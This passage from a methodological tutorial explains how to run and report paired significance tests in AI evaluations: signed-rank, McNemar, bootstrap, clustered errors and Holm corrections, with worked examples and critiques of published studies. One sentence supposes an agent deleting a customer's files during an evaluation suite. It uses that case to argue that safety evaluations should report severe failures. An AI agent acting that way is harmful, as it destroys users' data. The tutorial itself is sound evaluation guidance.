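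An evaluator who ran all three tests could choose between p-values of 0.028, 0.039 and 0.289 after seeing the results, which is a good reason to name the test in the plan.

### The size of the difference

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate accompanies the signed-rank test and measures how much better the system is, which the p-value of 0.039 doesn't. To compute it, the evaluator averages every difference with itself and with every other difference. For example, +12 and −3 average 4.5. Eight differences give 36 averages, and the estimate is their median, 6 points. The mean difference is also 6 here, but if the 60-point gain replaced the 15-point one, the mean would rise to 11.6 and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate would increase much less.

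Removing the three smallest and the three largest of the same 36 averages leaves a confidence interval from 0.5 to 12 points. Removing three from each end corresponds to a rank sum of 3, which had a p-value of 10/256, so the confidence level is 1 − 10/256, or about 96%. An interval with exactly 95% confidence isn't possible because so few pairs allow only certain levels.

When there are no zeros, the number of averages below zero equals the negative rank sum, so the interval excludes zero exactly when the test rejects at the matching level. Here, three of the 36 averages are below zero (−3, −2 and −1), and the negative rank sum is also 3. The interval is more informative because it shows that the data fit anything from a negligible gain to a very large one.

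The rank-biserial correlation measures how consistently the differences favour one side. It is the difference between the rank sums divided by their total:

$$r=\frac{33-3}{36}=0.83.$$

The rank-biserial correlation equals 1 if every difference is positive, −1 if every difference is negative, and 0 if the two rank sums are equal. It doesn't measure the number of points gained. Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 translate four newspaper editorials from Spanish into Chinese with different prompts. Two professional translators agreed on the errors in each translation, which gave a score out of 10. A prompt that assigned the model the role of an expert translator raised the average score by 0.48 points over a plain request. A fuller brief, which also described the article, its readers and its purpose,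 raised it by 0.81. Both prompts beat the plain request in all 12 paired comparisons, so both have a correlation of 1.00 and the same p-value, although the fuller brief produced a much larger gain.

Reports sometimes omit even the direction of the difference. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, used signed-rank tests to compare human-written summaries with those of five language models. Their table of test results shows only stars for significance. Claude Opus 4.6 has two stars for both informativeness and coherence, but people rated the human summaries as more informative and Claude's as more coherent. Readers have to find the direction and size of each difference elsewhere in the paper.

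### What the test assumes

The null hypothesis of the signed-rank test is that the differences are symmetric about zero, meaning that a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size. This is true if the component under test has no effect, because the two configurations are then interchangeable and swapping their labels doesn't change the distribution of their differences. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent of one another.

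The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the median difference is zero only if the differences are symmetric around some centre, which is then both their mean and their median. People often describe it as a test of the median difference, as *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does, but real differences are often skewed. For example, a scaffold might help a little on most tasks and fail badly on a few.

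Suppose a system gains 1 point on 60 of 100 tasks and loses 3 points on the other 40. The median difference is +1. Each gain gets a rank of 30.5 and each loss a rank of 80.5, so the rank sums are 1,830 for the gains and 3,220 for the losses. The test rejects the null hypothesis (p ≈ 0.013) in the baseline's favour, even though the median difference is positive.

The test doesn't compare means either, so a significant result doesn't show that the system's average score is higher. If the system instead gains 1 point on 80 tasks and loses 4 points on 20, the mean difference is zero, but the rank sums are 3,240 and 1,810, and the test favours the system (p ≈ 0.009).

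For skewed differences, the test responds to whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is more often positive or negative. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate describes the centre of those averages, called the pseudomedian. Rank-based measures can disagree with the mean in real data too. When Lai and Li compared the expert-role prompt with one that only described the article, the mean difference was 0.03 points in favour of the role prompt, but the rank-biserial correlation was −0.11. Neither value is distinguishable from zero, so the example only illustrates that the two statistics measure different things.

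The test also requires differences whose sizes can be compared. Hauck and colleagues, who tested retrieval on questions about a fictional world, applied the test to ratings from 1 to 5. They considered it suitable because it uses the relative sizes of differences instead of their exact values. But ranking treats a fall from 5 to 3 as equal to a fall from 3 to 1. They told their rating model to give a 1 whenever an answer seemed to contradict the reference answer, so the second fall may be far more serious than the first. An evaluator who trusts the order of the ratings but not the distances between them should use the sign test.

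### Zeros and larger samples

Wilcoxon's method drops zero differences before ranking. In 1959, the statistician John Pratt proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences and dropping them afterwards. The remaining differences then keep the higher ranks they would have had if the zeros had been tiny gains or losses.

Suppose the system and the baseline had tied on suite 8, so that its difference was 0 instead of +4. Wilcoxon's treatment drops the zero and leaves seven differences, with ranks 1 to 7. The two losses still have ranks 1 and 2, and the p-value is 10/128 = 0.078. Pratt's treatment gives the zero rank 1, so the losses have ranks 2 and 3, for a sum of 5. Six patterns of the ranks from 2 to 8 have a sum of 5 or less, so the p-value is 12/128 = 0.094. The two treatments usually lead to similar conclusions, but a report with many zero differences should specify which one it used.

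Zero differences are common when scores are coarse. Hauck and colleagues had a model reason in German or French before answering German questions. German reasoning was rated higher on 182 of the 585 questions and French on 138, while the other 265 were tied. The signed-rank test gives an unadjusted p-value of 0.0027, compared with about 0.016 for a sign test on the same wins and losses, so German's advantage must come partly from larger differences when it wins. They do not say how they treated the zeros. Under either treatment, the result mainly concerns the 320 questions where the ratings differed, and readers need to know that 45% of the questions were tied. The mean gain of 0.21 points on the five-point scale includes the ties.

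Counting sign patterns by hand soon becomes impractical, since 30 pairs have over a billion. Software can still do the exact calculation efficiently, but for larger samples or data with ties it usually switches to a normal approximation. If the null hypothesis is true, each rank *k* enters the positive sum with probability one half, contributing *k*/2 to its mean and *k*²/4 to its variance. Adding these up for all *n* ranks gives

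$$\text{mean}=\frac{n(n+1)}{4},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{24}.$$

The evaluator subtracts this mean from either rank sum, divides by the square root of the variance, and looks up the result in the normal distribution. Ties reduce the variance slightly. For the eight suites, the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is 7.14, so the smaller rank sum, 3, gives (3 − 18)/7.14 = −2.10. The approximate p-value is 0.036, close to the exact 0.039.

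Data from Wu and colleagues let us try the test on a real result. They trained a small program to choose between a language model's two answers to each non-English question, one produced in the original language and one produced after translating the question into English. Using DeepSeek-v3.1, they compared the program with always translating, across 28 combinations of language and benchmark. According to the published accuracies, which have one decimal place, the program did better on 22, worse on 3 and equally well on 3. Dropping the 3 zero differences leaves 25, with rank sums of 286.5 and 38.5. The expected sum is 162.5 and the standard deviation, corrected for tied ranks, is 37.1. Each rank sum is therefore 3.34 standard deviations from the expected sum, which gives a p-value of about 0.0008. Wu and colleagues report 0.00087, presumably because they used unrounded accuracies.

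The evidence that the program beats always translating is therefore fairly strong, but the median gain is only 0.3 percentage points. To get it, a user has to generate two answers to every question instead of one. A reader who saw only "p < 0.001" might expect a much more useful improvement.

### The smallest possible p-value

The result is most extreme when every difference has the same sign. This happens in only two of the 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, all positive and all negative, so the two-sided p-value cannot be smaller than 2/2ⁿ.

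| Pairs | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.0039 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.0005 |

With five pairs, a system can win every comparison by 50 points and still not reach the usual 0.05 level, because the exact p-value is 0.0625. The normal approximation gives 0.043, which looks significant. Evaluators with few pairs should therefore use the exact calculation.

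The limit also makes it important to count the pairs correctly. Both of Lai and Li's prompts reached the smallest possible p-value for 12 pairs, 0.0005. But these pairs came from only four articles, each translated with prompts in three languages, and three translations of the same article are unlikely to be independent. Averaging over the languages would leave four pairs, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, so this test could not have produced a significant result however good the prompts were.

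The context experiment by Ellington and colleagues shows how the limit affects a well-documented study. On nine tasks, they gave Claude less and less information and compared the strength of its simple baselines with the strength it reached when given the full paper and all the training data. On their scale, a trivial predictor has a strength of 0 and the published method has a strength of 1. They could not prepare one task for three of the conditions.

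| Information Claude received | Paired tasks | Median change in strength | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, all training data | 9 | −0.021 | 0.219 |
| No paper text, all training data | 9 | −0.012 | 0.500 |
| Abstract, half the training data | 8 | −0.021 | 0.547 |
| Abstract, a tenth of the training data | 8 | −0.118 | 0.445 |
| Abstract, test inputs, no training data | 8 | −0.487 | 0.0391 |
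| Abstract only | 9 | −0.876 | 0.0273 |
| Names of the data columns and the metric only | 9 | −0.866 | 0.0273 |

The p-values include Holm's correction for seven comparisons, which multiplies the smallest p-value by seven and later ones by smaller factors. The 0.0273 is 7 × 2/512, so its unadjusted value was 2/512, the smallest possible with nine tasks. The 0.0391 is 5 × 2/256, so its unadjusted value was 2/256, the smallest possible with eight. Strength therefore fell on every task in all three conditions without training data.

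This is good evidence that Claude needed the training data on these tasks. The p-values don't measure how much the data helped, because they would have been identical if strength had fallen by 0.01 on each task. The median changes show the size of the effect, which is large. How far the result extends to other tasks is a matter of judgement, since Ellington and colleagues chose these nine partly for short running times and partly from earlier results, to include both easy and hard ones.

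The study nearly had too few tasks to find any significant effect. If all seven comparisons had used eight tasks, the smallest possible adjusted p-value would have been 7 × 0.0078 = 0.055, which is above the 0.05 threshold. Removing all the useful information would then have been "not significant" even if strength had fallen on all eight tasks.

This makes the results for reduced training data hard to interpret. With a tenth of the data, the median drop was 0.118, which is more than a tenth of the distance between a trivial predictor and the published method. The adjusted p-value of 0.445 corresponds to an unadjusted 0.148, with rank sums of 29 and 7 and a rank-biserial correlation of 0.61 in the direction of worse performance. If the drops were equally consistent on about 20 tasks, and the other comparisons stayed as they were, the result would be borderline significant after correction.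 The 0.445 therefore doesn't show that a tenth of the data is enough, because there were too few tasks to rule out an effect. Ellington and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and report only that the drops are in the same direction but not significant.

In their figures, the size of the drop also depends on how it is summarized. Across the eight tasks, the median strength was 0.89 with all the data and 0.62 with a tenth of it, a difference of 0.27, but the median of the eight individual drops was less than half of that. The two results can differ because the median task in one condition need not be the median task in the other, so subtracting the medians discards the pairing. Ellington and colleagues caution that the signed-rank test doesn't directly test whether the two medians are equal.

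### Choosing between ranks and the mean

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Janez Demšar, 2006) contains the best-known argument for using the signed-rank test in machine learning. Demšar recommended it over the t-test for the common case of comparing two methods on several datasets. A gain of 5 points may be much harder to achieve on one dataset than on another, so it is unclear what the average gain means. There are also usually too few datasets to check whether the differences are normally distributed, and one exceptional dataset can dominate a t-test. The signed-rank test only requires that larger differences count for more. Demšar acknowledged that the t-test is more powerful when its assumptions hold.

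The argument applies well to Ellington and colleagues' data because their tasks use different metrics. It applies less well when all items share a scale and the evaluator wants to know the total effect.

A company that will run a system on 10,000 tasks can multiply the mean difference by 10,000 to estimate how many more tasks the system will complete, but it cannot do this with a rank sum or a Hodges–Lehmann estimate. In the earlier example with 80 gains of 1 point and 20 losses of 4, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is +1 and the signed-rank test favours the system, so a buyer who relied on either result would pay for a system that leaves the total score unchanged.

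Ranking also limits the influence of extreme results, which protects the comparison if a broken grader produces one. But if the extreme result is a real disaster, such as an agent deleting a customer's files in one suite out of eight, the test counts it as only slightly worse than the next-largest loss. This is a strong reason for safety evaluations, where rare and severe failures often matter most, to also report the mean and describe the worst cases individually.

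For the eight suites, the t-based 95% interval for the mean difference is 0.9 to 11.1 points. The interval assumes the differences are roughly normal, which matters less as the number of independent pairs grows. An interval for the mean is usually the better main result for hundreds of independent items scored on one scale, but the signed-rank test and its interval are easier to defend for a handful of suites that use different metrics.

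To test the actual differences without assuming normality, an evaluator can count sign patterns in the same way but skip the ranking. The losses in the example total 4 points, and only five of the 256 sign patterns give total losses of 4 or less. The two-sided p-value is again 10/256, although the two methods often differ on other data. This version still assumes symmetry about zero, so it doesn't solve the problem of skewed differences.

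A report on eight suites can also print all eight differences in one line. Readers could then see that the system gained most on suites where the baseline scored below 40% and lost slightly on the two easiest suites. A customer whose work resembles suites 3 and 7 has no reason to expect a 6-point improvement, but could not have learned this from a p-value or an interval for the average.

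## Pass/fail outcomes, repeated runs and many comparisons

The eight suites had percentage scores, but many agent evaluations mark each task as pass or fail. The right statistical test depends on the kind of score, the number of independent items and the number of systems being compared.

| Data | Test | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores on hundreds of independent items | Paired t-test or sign flipping | Mean difference with its interval |
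| Graded scores on a few items, or on different scales | Exact signed-rank test | Hodges–Lehmann estimate and every difference |
| Pass or fail, one run per item | McNemar's exact test | Difference in pass rates with its interval |
| Several runs per item | Average within each item, then treat as graded scores | Number of runs |
| Items in related groups | Clustered standard error, or resampling of whole groups | Number of groups |
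| Three or more systems | Paired tests with Holm's correction | Every comparison made |

### McNemar's test on the guardrail

When tasks are scored pass/fail, the difference for each task can only be +1, 0 or −1. In the invented company's test, the unguarded agent completed 136 of the 200 ordinary tasks and the guarded agent completed 124. Suppose the individual results are as follows.

| | Guarded agent succeeds | Guarded agent fails |
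|---|---|---|
| **Unguarded agent succeeds** | 116 | 20 |
| **Unguarded agent fails** | 8 | 56 |

The signed-rank test drops the 172 tasks on which the two configurations agree. The other 28 differences all have size 1, so they share the average rank of 14.5. The rank sums are 20 × 14.5 = 290 and 8 × 14.5 = 116, which are just the counts 20 and 8 multiplied by a constant. The signed-rank test is therefore equivalent here to the sign test, which on pass/fail pairs is the same as McNemar's exact test.

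Statisticians call the 28 tasks with different results discordant pairs. If the guardrail had no effect, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of 8 or fewer heads in 28 tosses:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{28}{k}\,0.5^{28} \approx 0.036.$$

The loss is 12 tasks, or 6 percentage points, and the formula for paired pass rates gives a 95% interval from 0.9 to 11.1 points. An evaluator who treated the two runs as unrelated samples would get p = 0.21 and might report that the guardrail does not lower the pass rate.

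Suppose 50 attacks succeed only without the guardrail and 2 succeed only with it. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹³, and the reduction of 24 points has an interval from 18 to 30. The guardrail clearly stops attacks. It probably also lowers performance on ordinary tasks, but the drop could be anywhere from negligible to serious.

Tasks on which both configurations agree don't affect the p-value, but they affect the size of the difference. If the company added 1,800 tasks that both configurations complete, p would still be 0.036, but the loss would fall from 6 points to 0.6. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes 8 failures and breaks 1 success. The gain is 35 points, but the p-value is 0.039, about the same as for the guardrail's 6-point loss.

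Some reports use an approximate version of the test. With *b* and *c* for the two discordant counts, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the statistic (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), while *LLMAdBench* (2026) subtracts 1 from the gap between *b* and *c* before squaring it. On the company's ordinary tasks, the two versions give p-values of 0.023 and 0.038. A common rule, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows, is to use the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs. Computers can easily run the exact test on larger numbers of pairs too, so there is little reason to approximate.

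### Sign flipping and the bootstrap

McNemar's test is a special case of the sign-flipping test. On pass/fail results, flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing, so only the discordant pairs, where one configuration passes and the other fails, matter. The sign-flipping test also works for graded scores because it counts sign patterns without ranking the differences. When there are too many patterns to list, the evaluator flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the mean difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

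*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that runs this test and several others on a table of individual results. With up to 12 items, the library tries every pattern of signs. With more, it draws *R* patterns at random, and the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(*R* + 1). For 10,000 patterns, that minimum is about 0.0001.

The paired bootstrap is mainly used to get a confidence interval. The program draws 200 tasks at random, with replacement, from the company's 200, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each task's two results together and computes the mean difference between them. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the mean differences form the interval, which here would again run from about 1 to 11 points.

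To get a p-value from the bootstrap, evalci subtracts the observed mean from every difference, so that the differences average zero. It then counts how often a resampled mean is at least 6 points from zero, which would happen about 3% of the time on the ordinary tasks. Unlike sign flipping, this method doesn't assume that gains and losses are symmetric, so it suits a claim about the mean when the differences are skewed.

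The bootstrap needs plenty of items. If two configurations agree on all 20 tasks in a test, every resample has a mean difference of zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if they were known to be identical. But configurations that disagree on 14% of such tasks would still agree on all 20 about one time in twenty. The normal-distribution formula fails in the same way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against that formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and finds that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly there. The company's 200 tasks are near this limit. A standard small-sample adjustment, which adds half a task to each of the four cells, changes the interval only slightly, giving 0.8 to 11.1 points.

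### Repeated runs

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes the variation between runs of the same system to the hardware, the environment, the evaluation procedure and the way models select words. Running each task several times averages out some of this variation but doesn't increase the number of tasks.

If the company runs both configurations five times on its 200 tasks, it has 1,000 pairs of results but only 200 independent pairs. If the agent does exactly the same thing every time, the four extra runs add no new information. Yet the discordant counts rise from 20 and 8 to 100 and 40, and the p-value from McNemar's test falls below one in a million. Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent is called pseudoreplication, or false replication.

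The remedy is to average the runs within each task first. If the system succeeds on a task in four of five runs without the guardrail and two of five with it, that task contributes a single difference of −0.4. The evaluator then tests 200 graded differences with a paired t-test or sign flipping.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much extra runs can help. Let τ again be the true effect on one item and σ² the variance of luck in one run, assumed equal for both configurations. With *K* runs of each configuration on *n* items, the mean difference has variance

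$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)+2\sigma^2/K}{n}.$$

More runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from luck. In Miller's example there are 198 questions, Var(τ) is 1/9 and σ² is 1/6. With one run, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points. With ten runs, the difference detectable at that same 80% rate falls to about 7.5 points, and no number of runs can lower it below 6.6. An evaluator who treated the 1,980 pairs from ten runs as independent would wrongly conclude that the test could detect a difference of 4.2 points.

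Miller advises against removing the luck by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Doing so changes the system under test and can increase the variation between questions. If a model answers one true/false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at temperature zero it would always get the first right and the second wrong.

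A large total number of evaluations can also hide how few items a comparison has. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reports 22,140 evaluations from 27 prompt conditions, five models and 164 programming problems. A comparison between two prompts for one model still has only 164 pairs, and the paper correctly pairs the results by problem.

### Questions that come in groups

Different items can also be related. A reading test may ask sixteen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that treats each passage as the independent unit. For a paired comparison, let $d_{ic}$ be the difference on question *i* in group *c* and $\bar d$ the mean difference over all *n* questions. The standard error is

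$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a group before the total is squared. If the deviations all have the same sign, they make the standard error larger, and if they are unrelated, they mostly cancel.

Miller measured the effect on single-model scores for three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. The last column, calculated from the ratios, shows how many unrelated questions would give the same precision.

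| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (school reading tests) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its scores are less precise. The adjustment for questions that share a passage is often smaller for a difference between two configurations, because subtracting one score from the other removes the difficulty that the passage poses for both.

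Agent tests often contain hidden groups of related tasks. Suppose the company wrote its 200 ordinary tasks by making four versions of each of 50 requests, and the guardrail treats all four versions alike. The 20 losses and 8 gains then count as only 5 losses and 2 gains, and the p-value rises from 0.036 to 0.45. Language tests raise a similar problem. In *MAMELOSHNLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) compared their Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B on 460 occurrences of forms of the verb "to be". Their model identified the dictionary form 20.0% of the time and Llama 8.9%, with a p-value below 10⁻⁹. But a model that learns one common form may get every occurrence of it right, so the evidence is weaker than 460 separate words would provide.

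*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, a difference with a correct p-value of 0.33 appears to have a p-value of 0.05. A useful check from the paper is to compare two samples from the same model. If such comparisons are significant much more than 5% of the time, the analysis is wrong.

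### Correcting for several comparisons

Each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons produced at least one false finding in 19.2% of the simulated evaluations.

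The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons. It lowered the error rate in the simulation to 4.2%. Holm's correction gives the same protection but detects more real differences. Suppose the company tests whether each of three guardrails reduces ordinary task success, and guardrail C is the one tested above.

| Guardrail | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
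|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| B | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.036 |

Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies them by 3, 2 and 1, which gives 0.036, 0.060 and 0.036. An adjusted value cannot be lower than the one before it, so C's value rises to 0.060. Only the loss from guardrail A is significant at the 5% level.

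The Benjamini–Hochberg method multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons and divides by its rank, which gives 0.036, 0.045 and 0.036. Under this method, an adjusted value can't be higher than the next one, so B's value falls to 0.036 and all three losses are significant. The method is less strict than Holm because it limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims made, whereas Holm keeps the chance of making even one false claim below 5%. An evaluator screening 100 prompts for promising candidates can tolerate a few false leads and might choose Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm is safer when a single false claim would do damage, as in a published ranking.

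Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid however the tests are related, but the usual Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independence or a suitable kind of positive dependence. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) is therefore mistaken when it prefers Benjamini–Hochberg for its 23 comparisons partly on the grounds that Bonferroni assumes independent tests.

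Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to published MMLU scores for nine models, which imply 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, because Holm's method never gives a larger unadjusted p-value a smaller adjusted one. A rough calculation from the published accuracies puts their unadjusted p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03, so all eight gaps would have been significant without the correction. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models' results as independent samples. A paired test on the individual answers would probably be more sensitive and might find some of the three gaps significant.

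Mandujano Reyes, who did have individual answers, compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers 14 subjects. The models' performance differed significantly in an overall test (p = 0.0005), and five of the 15 paired comparisons were significant before correction. The last column is calculated from his p-values.

| Comparison | Lead | Paired p-value | Survives Holm | Survives Benjamini–Hochberg |
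|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1 over Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 5.3 points | below 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 over Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 4.0 points | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral v0.1 over Yi-6B | 3.8 points | 0.003 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral v0.1 over Qwen1.5 Chat | 3.7 points | 0.009 | No | Yes |
| Yi-6B Chat over Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 3.3 points | 0.010 | No | Yes |

None of the five gaps between adjacent models in the ranking was significant, even without correction for multiple comparisons. The data can separate Mistral v0.1 from two of the weaker models but don't support a full ranking of the six.

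Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed model, which estimates the effects of models, subjects and questions together. In that analysis, two comparisons were significant after Bonferroni's correction. Mistral v0.1's lead over Yi-6B narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. It would have been significant under Holm's correction, which sets a limit of 0.05/13 = 0.0038 for the third-smallest p-value.

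The mixed model allows some subjects to be harder than others, but it assumes each model's advantage is the same in every subject. Its overall test gave the same result as an analysis that ignored subjects. If Mistral's lead came mainly from a few subjects, a claim about new subjects, unlike a claim about these 14 alone, would need a larger standard error, such as one from Miller's formula with differences grouped by subject.

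### How many pairs are enough

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. The sample-size formula for the non-inferiority test also works here. If *D* is the share of tasks that are discordant and δ the true difference, the number of tasks needed for 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,D}{\delta^2}.$$

In the company's test, 14% of ordinary tasks were discordant. If that share stays the same, the formula gives the following requirements, and the exact test needs slightly more.

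| True difference | Split of discordant pairs | Discordant pairs needed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 71 to 29 | about 43 | about 310 |
| 3 points | 61 to 39 | about 170 | about 1,220 |
| 1 point | 54 to 46 | about 1,540 | about 11,000 |

The company had only 28 discordant pairs, so if the guardrail lowers the score by 6 points, the test's chance of a significant result was not much better than even. Differences that reach significance in tests this small also tend to be overestimates, because chance has often enlarged them. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions under favourable assumptions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

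A small test can easily miss a real difference. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) compares how well four models catch errors in 346 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone caught 39 and DeepSeek-V3.2 alone caught 50, a lead of 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek (p = 0.289). The 95% interval, calculated from these counts, runs from a 2.2-point lead for Gemini to an 8.5-point lead for DeepSeek. An 8.5-point lead could matter a great deal to a user choosing between the models. Confirming a true lead of 3.2 points would take about 2,000 cases.

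Some observed gaps are too small for any practical test to confirm. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes two models on a public leaderboard that disagreed on 241 questions and whose totals differed by one correct answer. Confirming that gap would take about 2.4 million questions, though the paper warns against treating this figure as a precise sample size because the observed difference is close to zero. For planning, evaluators should base the sample size on the smallest difference that would matter. A claim that two configurations perform equally well needs a margin fixed in advance, as in a non-inferiority test, but the test must rule out differences larger than the margin in both directions.

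### DreamGuard's nine significance tests

Lin and colleagues use nine signed-rank tests to support their claims for DreamGuard, a small network that estimates the risk of an agent's next action. They pair the results by agent run and compare DreamGuard with the strongest rival on each benchmark, which is a demanding baseline. Because the outcomes are all yes or no, such as whether the guardrail intervened correctly, these tests are equivalent to sign tests. The appendix lists only "p < 0.01" or "p < 0.05" for each test. Readers would also need the two discordant counts, meaning the number of runs that favoured each system, to check the tests.

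The missing direction matters because DreamGuard doesn't always perform better. On AgentDojo, AgentDoG-1.5 caught almost exactly the same share of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 19.6% of safe runs, about 10 points lower than DreamGuard's rate. Unless nearly all the runs were unsafe, AgentDoG-1.5 made more correct decisions. On ASSE-Security, TRACES intervened before the first harmful action in 48.4% of unsafe runs, compared with 34.8% for DreamGuard. Both comparisons have "p < 0.05", which a reader could mistake for evidence in DreamGuard's favor.

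In the live test, the agent stayed safe in 35 of the 48 unsafe cases with DreamGuard and in 32 with TS-Guard, its closest rival. It completed the same number of harmless cases with each. With a net lead of three cases, McNemar's two-sided p-value is at least 0.25, and it is that low only if the outcomes differed in exactly three cases, all favouring DreamGuard. More generally, a net lead of fewer than six cases can't bring the p-value below 0.05. The appendix nevertheless reports "p < 0.05" for this comparison.

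The explanation may be that Lin and colleagues ran the experiment three times with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Treating the three runs as separate cases would be false replication. Averaging the runs within each case would be legitimate, and it could produce a significant result if the lead came from small differences across at least six cases. The appendix doesn't specify how the test handled the three runs.

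It also reports DreamGuard's safety rate as 72.92 ± 2.08 and TS-Guard's as 66.67 ± 0.00. These ranges reflect only the variation between runs on the same 48 cases. The standard error from the choice of cases is much larger, about 6.4 points for DreamGuard.

In the timing comparison on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up over many steps, DreamGuard's early intervention rate of 96.3% corresponds to 26 of 27 unsafe runs. TRACES's rate of 87.1% is impossible with 27 runs but corresponds to 27 of 31. If the two guardrails had different numbers of runs, some runs had no counterpart and could not be included in a paired test.

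Lin and colleagues do not mention any correction for the nine tests. Holm's method would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/9 = 0.0056, and readers can't apply it because they have only upper limits on the p-values. DreamGuard may still be the better guardrail on several benchmarks. On SafetyDrift, for example, DreamGuard and TRACES caught the same share of unsafe runs, but DreamGuard's false alarm rate was 3.7% and TRACES's was 33.3%.

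### What the report must state

A reader should be able to check the comparison from the report alone. For the invented guardrail, this takes a short table.

| | Ordinary tasks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 unrelated tasks | 200 unrelated attacks |
| Runs of each configuration per item | 1 | 1 |
| Success without and with the guardrail | 68% and 62% | 30% and 6% |
| Pairs | 200, of which 28 discordant | 200, of which 52 discordant |
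| Succeeded only without, only with | 20, 8 | 50, 2 |
| Difference, 95% interval | −6 points, −11.1 to −0.9 | −24 points, −30.2 to −17.8 |
| Test | McNemar's exact, two-sided | McNemar's exact, two-sided |
| p-value, Holm-corrected for 2 comparisons | 0.036 | below 0.001 |

The number of comparisons must include any that the evaluator ran but left out of the report. If the items come in groups, the report should also give the number of groups. Graded scores have no equivalent of the discordant counts, so Miller recommends publishing the correlation between the two sets of scores. Readers can combine it with each configuration's standard error to calculate the standard error of the difference. Publishing the individual results is better still, because it lets readers rerun the analysis with a different test, grouping or correction.
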